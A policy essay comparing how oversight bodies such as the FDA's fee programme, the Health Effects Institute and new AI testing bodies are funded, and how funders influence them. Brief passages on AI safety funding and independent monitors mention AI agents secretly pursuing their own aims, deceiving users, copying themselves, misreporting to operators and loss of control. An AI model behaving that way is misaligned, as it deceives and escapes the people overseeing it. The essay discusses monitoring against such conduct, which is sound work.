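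Faster review also saves lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even if that comparison overstates the fees' benefit, patients share the companies' interest in avoiding delay. But companies also want to keep profitable drugs on sale, and patients do not share that interest when a drug proves harmful.

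The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 includes a discretionary, one-time extension of a review's goal date, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Reviewers could take more time on a difficult drug without it counting as a missed goal. The change would test Carpenter's explanation, because if deadline pressure causes the safety problems, drugs with an extension should have fewer of them than similar drugs approved just before their deadlines.

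### An institute with opposing sponsors

In the late 1970s, carmakers and the EPA both needed research on vehicle exhaust, because the Clean Air Act barred manufacturers from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health. But each had reason to distrust studies that the other had paid for. The founders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) wanted "trusted impartial science", in the words of HEI's *Energy Research Program* (2025), and had both sides fund the institute jointly.

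HEI's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and its first vice chairman was Donald Kennedy, who had recently led the FDA. Neither depended on the car industry for his reputation. The current board includes a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several public health professors, and none of its members is listed as an employee of the EPA or a vehicle maker.

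HigherGov, a database of government awards, sets out how a study proceeds under the EPA's current grant:

1. HEI writes a five-year research plan after consulting the EPA, companies and others.
2. About once a year it invites proposals on topics from the plan. Outside experts assess them, and HEI's Research Committee selects the best.
3. The board checks the selection process and gives final approval.
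4. The Research Committee oversees the work.
5. HEI's Review Committee has the finished report checked by experts and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses.
6. HEI publishes a report on every study it funds, together with the commentary.

Separating the two committees guards against bias, since people who chose a study and supervised it for three years will probably be inclined to think well of it. In 2025 the committees had no members in common, and all their members worked at universities, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025*. Unlike the brewers in the NIH alcohol trial, the sponsors have no formal part in choosing the scientists.

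The publication rule prevents sponsors from suppressing results they dislike. In 2025 HEI published a study that found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns. Carmakers, which have often fought such limits, helped pay for it. Another study that year, from HEI's energy programme, found that oil and gas operations were the main source of air pollution around its sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton among the programme's sponsors.

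HEI has also published results that weakened the case for regulation. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that a default setting in their statistics software had distorted an HEI-funded study of daily pollution and deaths in 90 American cities. Correcting the setting cut the estimated rise in deaths on more polluted days by about a third. HEI published the revised figures in 2003, along with new analyses of other studies that had used the same software.

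### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's hardest test came from two studies it had not funded. In 1993 Douglas Dockery of Harvard and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest. In 1995 a second team used American Cancer Society records on about half a million people and found that the death rate was 17 percent higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

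In 1997 the EPA relied on the two studies when it set the first national limits for fine particles. Industry groups, which faced large costs, and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable and wanted the raw data. Harvard would not release the records because it had promised participants that their medical details would stay private, and some critics suspected that it had something to hide.

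Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to let HEI organise an independent check. HEI appointed a panel of experts, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original researchers gave the team their data on condition that it kept the participants' identities confidential.

Krewski's team worked in two stages. In the first, it audited the data by comparing samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then tried to reproduce the published figures. In the second, to see whether a reasonable researcher could have reached a different answer, it tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out, such as local income, climate and other pollutants.

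| | Original increase in death rate | Increase in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities, most polluted city compared with least | 26 percent | 28 percent |
| American Cancer Society, most polluted area compared with least | 17 percent | 18 percent |

The audit found mistakes, including a programming error that had dropped part of the follow-up for some Six Cities participants, but correcting it barely changed the result. The second stage found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education. It also found that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths in the Cancer Society data, and that including it in the model weakened the link with fine particles. HEI published all these findings in 2000, three years after the dispute began.

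The design gave each side reasons to accept the outcome. The EPA and the vehicle makers both paid for HEI, so neither could easily dismiss it as controlled by the other. Krewski's team had no earlier findings to defend. The critics got an audit by outsiders and tests of their main objections, while Harvard kept its promise to its participants. Before anyone knew the results, HEI had also committed to publishing them. The report's finding on sulphur dioxide also gave the critics some support.

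The reanalysis was widely accepted, but not by everyone. Industry groups kept challenging the EPA's limits in court on other grounds. In 2013 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, subpoenaed the data from both studies. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that would have given less weight to research whose data outsiders could not examine, but a court threw it out within weeks. The reanalysis settled whether the researchers had calculated their results correctly, but it could not satisfy people who rejected any study whose data they could not see for themselves.

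AISI made a similar arrangement when it gave METR the Claude Mythos 5 transcripts, which the public can't read. HEI had a further advantage because the accused and the accuser had been funding it about equally for 17 years.

### What HEI's rules leave open

Sponsors still influence which questions HEI studies. The EPA's grant record describes the five-year plan as covering "research needs identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". No company can pick a study, but each can argue for a topic, and HEI has to keep its sponsors willing to pay. Neither the regulator nor the manufacturers have an obvious reason to support a subject that would embarrass them both.

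Volkswagen, now one of HEI's 19 sponsors from the vehicle industry, spent years selling diesel cars with software that cheated the EPA's emission tests. A different nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, commissioned the road tests that led to the company's exposure in 2015. HEI studies the health effects of pollution and doesn't check whether particular companies obey the law, so it had not failed at its job. But this division of labor suited the companies, and it had suited the EPA too, because the agency's own tests had missed the fraud.

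Within six years of HEI's founding, Congress asked its auditors at GAO to examine the institute's structure, credibility and cost-effectiveness (*Air Quality Standards*, 1986). HEI's slow pace is a practical limitation. The Six Cities reanalysis took three years, which was tolerable for a limit on fine particles that would last for decades, but an AI company may replace a model several times in that period.

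HEI's structure also depends on a balance between its sponsors, which has shifted towards industry. EPA says it provides half of HEI's core funds, and the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* refers to "balanced funding". But in the year to June 2025, EPA grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. HEI does not explain the fall in its accounts.

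The EPA's contracts for HEI's energy research more than doubled in the same year, to $5.1 million, so the agency still supplied over half of the institute's $13.3 million income. But HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, after a deficit of $2.2 million the year before. It ended the year with $5.9 million in net assets, and donors had restricted the use of about two thirds of that.

The EPA renewed its support for HEI in September 2025 with a grant of $15 million over five years, an average of $3 million a year. This is well below what industry has been giving. If the companies keep paying at the same rate, the agency will supply a little over a third of what it and the companies together give to the main programme. The grant was still welcome at a time when the EPA's leaders had proposed cutting the agency's whole budget by 54.4 percent, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA*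 (2025). HEI expected to start new studies in 2026 on satellite measurements of air quality.

Coefficient Giving, UNICEF and the World Bank help to pay for HEI's research on air pollution around the world, which is outside its main programme. Their money makes the institute less dependent on its two main sponsors, but it doesn't restore the balance between those two.

The sponsors may also disagree less often than they used to. The EPA's grant record lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the agency's goals for the money. If the EPA and the carmakers both come to prefer weaker limits, the same results will suit both. Equal payments would then protect HEI much less than they did in 1997, when its sponsors were on opposite sides of the argument.

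### Who decides, who pays and who publishes

| | FDA drug review | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | Congress, which requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective; companies choose which drugs to submit and help to set the timetable | HEI, after consulting the EPA, companies and others |
| Who can stop paying? | No company with drugs on the market, though Congress can let all the fees lapse | Any company, and the EPA |
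| Who reaches the findings? | The agency's staff | University researchers, with a separate commentary from the Review Committee |
| Who controls publication? | The agency, within laws that protect companies' confidential information | HEI, which publishes every study |

The compulsory fee gives the FDA a steadier income than HEI has, and it works even though the companies that pay it dislike some of the agency's decisions. Congress also chose to give those companies a permanent role in negotiating how the agency works, which a fee does not require. Congress could instead set the amount and the performance goals itself, after hearing from companies and patients on the same terms. It would lose some of the companies' practical knowledge, and they might lobby Congress instead, but they would no longer help the FDA draft its commitments. Anyone proposing a levy on AI developers would face the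 same choice.

Congress also set the criteria for drug review long before the fees existed. It has required proof of safety since 1938 and proof of effectiveness since 1962, so a drug company can press for a faster review but can't persuade reviewers to judge its drug on other criteria. AISI and NIST's testing centre have no comparable legal standard for AI models, so a fee would secure their budgets without settling which dangers they test for.

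HEI has better protection than the FDA at the publication stage, because it promises before it knows a study's result that it will publish it. The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves, but until 2025 it generally kept its rejection letters confidential, and companies could describe a rejection to investors in their own words. This secrecy came from rules on commercial information, not from industry payments, but it still left outsiders with a fuller record of the agency's approvals than of its rejections.

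Both arrangements take money from companies with an interest in the outcome. The FDA can do this because each company must pay regardless of what the agency decides. HEI's sponsors can leave, but for most of its history they wanted opposite results. The Alignment Project has neither protection. Its backers give voluntarily, and governments, AI developers and safety philanthropies all hope that alignment research succeeds, so none of them has a strong reason to object if the programme overlooks a question that would trouble them all.

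## Which protections hold, and against what

Few public AI bodies have a compulsory source of income or sponsors who want opposite results. Most rely instead on rules about who may take part in which decisions. The table compares only arrangements that have operated, so it omits the proposed NIST foundation.

| Arrangement | Source of money | Who sets the question | Who picks the people | Who controls access and publication | Who can withdraw |
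|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's model tests | British taxpayers; developers supply models | AISI, within ministers' remit | Ministers and AISI | Developers control access; AISI publishes | Ministers; any developer |
| Alignment Project | Public bodies, AI companies, philanthropies | AISI | AISI's reviewers and moderation board | Companies control their credits; AISI names the winners | Any backer |
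| US testing centre at NIST | Congress; developers supply models | The administration and Congress | The Commerce Department | Developers control access; publication terms are unclear | Congress; any developer |
| NSF's Fairness in AI | NSF and Amazon, half each | NSF's call, which names no drafters | NSF | Researchers publish; Amazon controls its own data | Either partner |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF three quarters, Open Philanthropy one quarter | NSF, after a year of negotiation | NSF | Researchers publish; donors could read proposals and reviews | Either partner |
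| National Academies machine learning study | Open Philanthropy | The Academies and the sponsor | The president of the National Academy of Sciences | The Academies | The sponsor, before signing |
| UN scientific panel | Three governments and one foundation | Its members | The Secretary-General and the General Assembly | The panel | Any donor; the General Assembly |
| World Health Organization | Dues and mostly earmarked gifts | Member states, then donors through what they fund | Member states choose its head, who hires staff | The organisation | Any donor or member state |
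| RAND | Mainly federal contracts, some gifts | Clients, or RAND's president for discretionary gifts | RAND | RAND, though advice to officials can stay private | Any client or donor |
| Horizon fellows | Mainly Open Philanthropy at the start | The host office | Horizon, then the host office | The host office | The donor; the host office |
| NIH alcohol trial | Five drinks companies and NIH | NIH staff and scientists, after talks with the companies | NIH staff, who favoured one scientist | NIH ended the trial before any results | Any company; NIH |
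| FDA drug review | Compulsory fees and Congress | Congress; companies help to set the timetable | The FDA | The FDA, within confidentiality law | Congress |
| Health Effects Institute | Vehicle makers and the EPA | The institute, after consulting sponsors | Its Research Committee | The institute, which publishes every study | Any company; the EPA |

Most of these bodies don't let funders choose the people involved. The clearest exception is the alcohol trial, in which the companies had met the favoured scientist before anyone applied for the grant. The bodies differ much more in who sets the question.

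Almost all funders can stop their funding. Developers don't pay for the tests at the British and American institutes, but they can still stop taking part. Governments can be as unreliable as private donors, as the World Health Organization found when the United States withdrew.

### What $10 million decides

A donor's share of a public body's budget can understate the donor's influence, because the body commits most of its money in advance to salaries, buildings and existing projects. Suppose a body has $100 million of public money, of which $90 million is already committed, and a donor adds $10 million for one subject. The donor supplies 9 percent of the $110 million budget but decides the use of half the $20 million that was still uncommitted.

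Different terms would give the same donor anything from no direct say to control of all $20 million.

| Terms of the gift | Donor's share of the budget | Open money tied to the donor's subject | Open money the body can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked for one subject | 9 percent | $10 million | $10 million |
| Unrestricted | 9 percent | None | $20 million |
| Pooled: five donors give $2 million each and the body chooses the subjects | 1.8 percent each | None | $20 million |
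| Matched: the body must add a dollar of its own for each dollar given | 9 percent | $20 million | None |

An unrestricted gift from one donor looks the same as a pooled gift until a donor threatens to leave. The single donor could withdraw half of the body's unrestricted money, while each member of the pool could withdraw a tenth. If the pool is limited to one subject, as the Alignment Project is, it restricts $10 million just as an earmark would, though no single donor controls it.

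Matching private gifts with public money gives the donor the most control, even though it sounds like a way for the public to get more for its money. At the ratio in NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy, three public dollars to one private, a gift of $3.3 million would commit all $10 million that the body had free to spend.

These figures assume that the body would have spent nothing on the donor's subject. If it had planned to spend $6 million on it, it could use the earmarked gift instead and move its own $6 million elsewhere. The donor's subject would gain only $4 million, and other subjects would gain $6 million. A matching condition prevents this. The donor's subject would get $20 million in total, and other subjects would lose $4 million that the body had planned to spend on them.

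A gift can also affect later budgets. If the $10 million pays for a new team for a year and the donor then leaves, keeping the team would use up all of the next year's uncommitted public money. The donor would still influence the agenda after it stopped paying.

### What each rule protects

Pooling, multi-year terms, caps and levies make it harder for a funder to punish a body by withdrawing its money. Independent selection, publication rights and recusal each protect particular decisions. The table shows how well nine protections cover the five decisions a funder might affect: the question, the people, the method, the findings and publication.

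| Protection | Decisions it protects | What a funder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None directly, though outsiders can scrutinise all five | Influence whatever leaves no record |
| Independent selection | People, and through them method and findings | Help to choose the subject, which affects who applies |
| Pooled funds | All five, if the donors want different things | Rely on other donors who share its aims |
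| Multi-year terms | Findings and publication, until renewal approaches | Fix the subject for years |
| Cap on one donor's share | All five, to a limited extent | Act together with other donors |
| Compulsory levy | Findings | Bargain as part of an industry over how the body works |
| Publication rights | Publication, and findings that outsiders can then check | Refuse access, so that there is nothing to publish |
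| Recusal | People, method and findings | Rely on people who share its views but not its finances |
| Intermediary | Mainly the choice of people | Influence the intermediary's instructions or replace it |

Disclosure is easy, but bodies often disclose the wrong things. The UN panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions. A list of gifts, even with amounts, would not have exposed the talks about the alcohol trial's design. To protect its agenda from donors' influence, a body would also have to record its contacts with possible donors from the first meeting, including those who never gave.

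A cap on each donor's share has to be measured against the right total. A rule that no donor may supply more than 10 percent of the budget would have allowed the $10 million gift in the example. A rule that no donor may supply more than 20 percent of the open money, meaning the part of the budget the body could still change, would have limited the gift to $2.5 million. The second cap is harder to administer because the body would have to state honestly how much of its money is open.

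Longer terms help most if the donor cannot take the money back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, meant to last six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one early without the trustees' consent. Meta therefore can't easily punish a member for a decision it dislikes, but the board will close if Meta stops topping up the trust.

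*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, and a company's computing credits as only partly so. That is a good reason to prefer cash to credits, but it applies less in the last year of a grant, when an evaluator who needs a renewal may start to worry about what the donor thinks.

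Publication rights protect AI testing less than they protect air pollution research. The Health Effects Institute can promise to publish every study partly because its researchers don't need a carmaker's permission to measure the air. A testing institute can make the same promise and still have nothing to publish if a developer refuses to share a model. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African AI evaluation projects and asked separately who designed the work and who controlled the money, computing and model access. Evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partially independent. The sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documents to classify, but AISI faces the same problem.

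Recusal works best for financial conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own its shares, but acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. A rule that excluded everyone with a firm view about AI risk would probably exclude most people who know how to test for it. A body could instead appoint people who disagree with each other, which protects the choice of questions as well as the findings.

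### The AI Safety Fund loses its intermediary

An intermediary can keep donors from choosing grantees, but someone has to write its instructions, pay it and replace it if it closes. The AI Safety Fund lost its intermediary less than two years after opening.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association they had founded that summer. The four companies, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn together committed more than $10 million. The money would go mainly towards new ways to test models for dangerous abilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that organises collaborations between companies, governments and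 charities, would run the fund.

An early version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently", but the companies still had several ways to influence it. The advisory committee would include "experts from AI companies" as well as outsiders, according to the launch text in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024). In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the Meridian Institute said it would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. The fund's mission was also "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum. Meridian could stop a company from picking a favourite grantee, but the fund's agenda was already partly set when Meridian began.

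In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an association of AI companies, took over the fund. The Forum now manages the money, including the philanthropies' contributions, that pays outsiders to test AI companies' models.

That December, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners from more than 100 proposals, with grants totaling over $5 million. Meridian was still in charge when the calls for proposals went out in late 2024. The announcement describes a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or specify whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choice.

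The winning projects could embarrass the companies. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. But the range of subjects is narrow. Judging by their titles, the projects deal with biological and cyber risks, the oversight of AI agents and models' resistance to attack, and none deals with discrimination, privacy or jobs. The fund never promised to cover those subjects. Its remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems, and the Forum, as the fund's manager, is well placed to decide which problems are urgent.

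There is no sign that the companies pushed Meridian out or that the Forum has favoured its members. The fund's weakness was that it had no independent intermediary ready to replace Meridian. The donors could have named one at the start, or agreed that any unspent money would go to a public funder such as the National Science Foundation.

### A levy paid into a common account

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to separate payment from control. Under their proposal, AI developers, and later the businesses that use their systems, would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. Each company's fee would depend on how much work it took to evaluate its systems. An administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators helped govern would hire an independent verifier for each job.

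Verifiers would compete by submitting plans that stated the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. The administrator would pay the winner as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. A developer could object that a verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block.

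This design would protect the people, the method and the findings better than any voluntary arrangement for AI described so far. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a precedent. It inspects the firms that audit American public companies, and the law requires those public companies to pay for it. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in more demand for evaluations, but their proposal also puts strict limits on evaluators.

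The main weakness of a levy on AI laboratories is that there are so few of them. The FDA's annual drug fee covers thousands of products. If six AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply about 17 percent of the fund, and a fee based on workload could make the largest share much higher. One bankruptcy or merger might leave the budget short. Six companies would also agree more easily than several thousand on what to demand from the administrator. Charging businesses that use AI would spread the cost and bring in payers who want to know whether the products they buy are safe.

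A levy could also make it easier for a government to take control. Legislators would have to create it, and Kalkar and colleagues want a public authority to approve the fund's budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the accounting board. In 2021 the commission removed the board's chairman a few months after a new president took office. Because its fees were compulsory, the board didn't depend on the goodwill of the companies that paid them, but the fees didn't protect it from the commission.

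### Accredited verifiers

Some American states have started by accrediting verifiers. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn official status as independent verifiers but does not require developers to hire them. Connecticut is testing a similar scheme with up to five verifiers. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits for catastrophic risks by outside auditors who are "financially independent" of them. That phrase will be hard to interpret if the developers pay the auditors' fees.

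Accreditation can show that a verifier is competent, but it does not by itself settle who chooses or pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Their official status did not prevent this, and it may have led investors to trust the ratings too much. A developer could shop among accredited verifiers in the same way unless someone else assigned the verifier.

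The choice would also be narrow, because few people are qualified to test advanced models, and many of them have the same training, friends and ideas about risk as the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues think developers' views already influence what the proposed laws would ask verifiers to study. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under that bill, the government couldn't act even if a verifier proved that a hiring system had discriminated against thousands of people. However, legislators also have their own reasons to worry about catastrophes after the incidents of 2026.

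Government licensing carries another risk. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would make the testing centre at NIST the main licensing authority for verifiers. That centre also has to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so it might hesitate to license a verifier whose reports foreign regulators would find useful.

In August 2026, the White House also said it did not plan to publish its framework for vetting unreleased models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only companies that chose to take part would know the details. Some secrecy is sensible if the tests involve weapons, but it prevents outsiders from judging the testing agenda. If one government licensed the verifiers and also kept the criteria secret, it would have more control over AI testing than any donor has had over the bodies in the table.

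### Money from outside the industry

Bollinger and colleagues, who called for sustained non-industry funding of independent monitors, also propose methods that do not require developers' cooperation. A developer could not end most of this work by withdrawing access to a model. Monitors would search conversations that users post online for signs that an AI system is deceiving people. They would also check public records of internet infrastructure for systems that are copying themselves or making unexpected connections, and compare what a system told its operators with what it actually did.

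The proposal's main weakness is the evidence available to it. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that monitors using only public sources could not detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most useful records belong to the companies. Philanthropic money can pay someone to examine those records but can't make a company hand them over. The proposal therefore relies partly on government institutes for access to private data. This would bring back some dependence on governments, though Bollinger and colleagues want an international network that no single country controls.

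Even a donor with no AI shares would have its own views about which dangers matter. If one such donor paid for the whole network, it could influence the agenda more than any of the Alignment Project's backers can.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and each will hire an outside auditor. The auditor is one of four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks those controls, the auditor assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

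On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire an auditor a month before it has to finish the standards the auditor will presumably use.

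The accord gives the companies a large say in four of the five decisions. They design the controls and will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they largely determine what the auditors examine and how. They also choose the auditors. The auditors' reports go to the board, and the accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not require anyone to publish them. The auditors reach their own findings, but they will probably want the company to hire them again. The independent directors could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor themselves and protecting it from the managers whose work it criticises.

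An audit can still be useful when the audited company pays for it. Public companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but American law imposes other checks on those auditors. The accounting oversight board inspects their work, and they may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Investors can also read the auditor's opinion. AI auditors have no equivalent inspector, and the accord sets no comparable limits on what else they may sell.

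The restriction on other services already matters in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so a harsh evaluation could hurt its own sales. Anthropic has promised its evaluators enough access to assess risks meaningfully, but Kalkar and colleagues consider this promise vague. They also report early tensions over what evaluators inside AI companies may publish.

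The best defence of the accord is that effective oversight often starts small. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examined fifty older forms of control, including football referees and arms inspections, and found that almost all began with one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Bank supervision, for example, began as an agreement among the banks and later became law. But the paper studied mechanisms that survived, so it can't show how often voluntary starts failed. The paper also calls for outside checkers who are neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, and an auditor under the accord would fail at least the first condition.

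The people involved disagree about whether the accord is a beginning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while President Trump praised "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text does not rule out later laws. Until then, a company could go further than the accord by letting an outside body choose its auditor and by promising to publish the audit report before it knows the findings.
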